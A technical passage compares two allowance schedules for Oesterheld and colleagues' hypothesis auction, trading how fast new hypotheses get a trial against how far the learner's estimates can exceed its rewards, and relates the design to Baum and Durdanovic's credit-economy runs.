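Oesterheld and colleagues' auction creates money by giving each hypothesis an allowance. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit over time, because a good hypothesis might lose its first few bets through bad luck and would otherwise never get another chance. But the average amount created per round must shrink towards zero, because it is an upper limit on how far the learner's estimates can exceed its rewards. The table compares the suggested allowance with a more generous one that also meets both conditions.

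| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Rounds before the tenth hypothesis can bid 0.5 from allowances alone | Limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | about 3 × 10²¹ | 0.012 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | about 660 | 0.10 |

The first formula limits overestimation but would take longer than the age of the universe to give the tenth hypothesis a serious trial, even at a thousand rounds per second. The second would do so within 660 rounds but allows about eight times as much overestimation. Strict conservation, with no allowance and no starting wealth, would remove this source of error but leave most hypotheses untested. All of them would bid zero at first, and once one had won a tie and earned a reward, it could outbid every untested rival for as long as its money lasted.

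This seems to conflict with Baum and Durdanovic's runs, in which outside money destroyed cooperation. One difference is that the allowances shrink. Another is that nobody receives the winner's bid, so no hypothesis can collect the money given to newcomers. In a credit economy, the previous owner receives the bid, but the accounting identity still limits the damage. Agents can't collect more of this money than the program creates, about 12 units in 1,000 rounds under the first formula. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also give each new agent an allowance in their general Hayek-type market, where sellers collect the bids, but they don't specify how large it should be.
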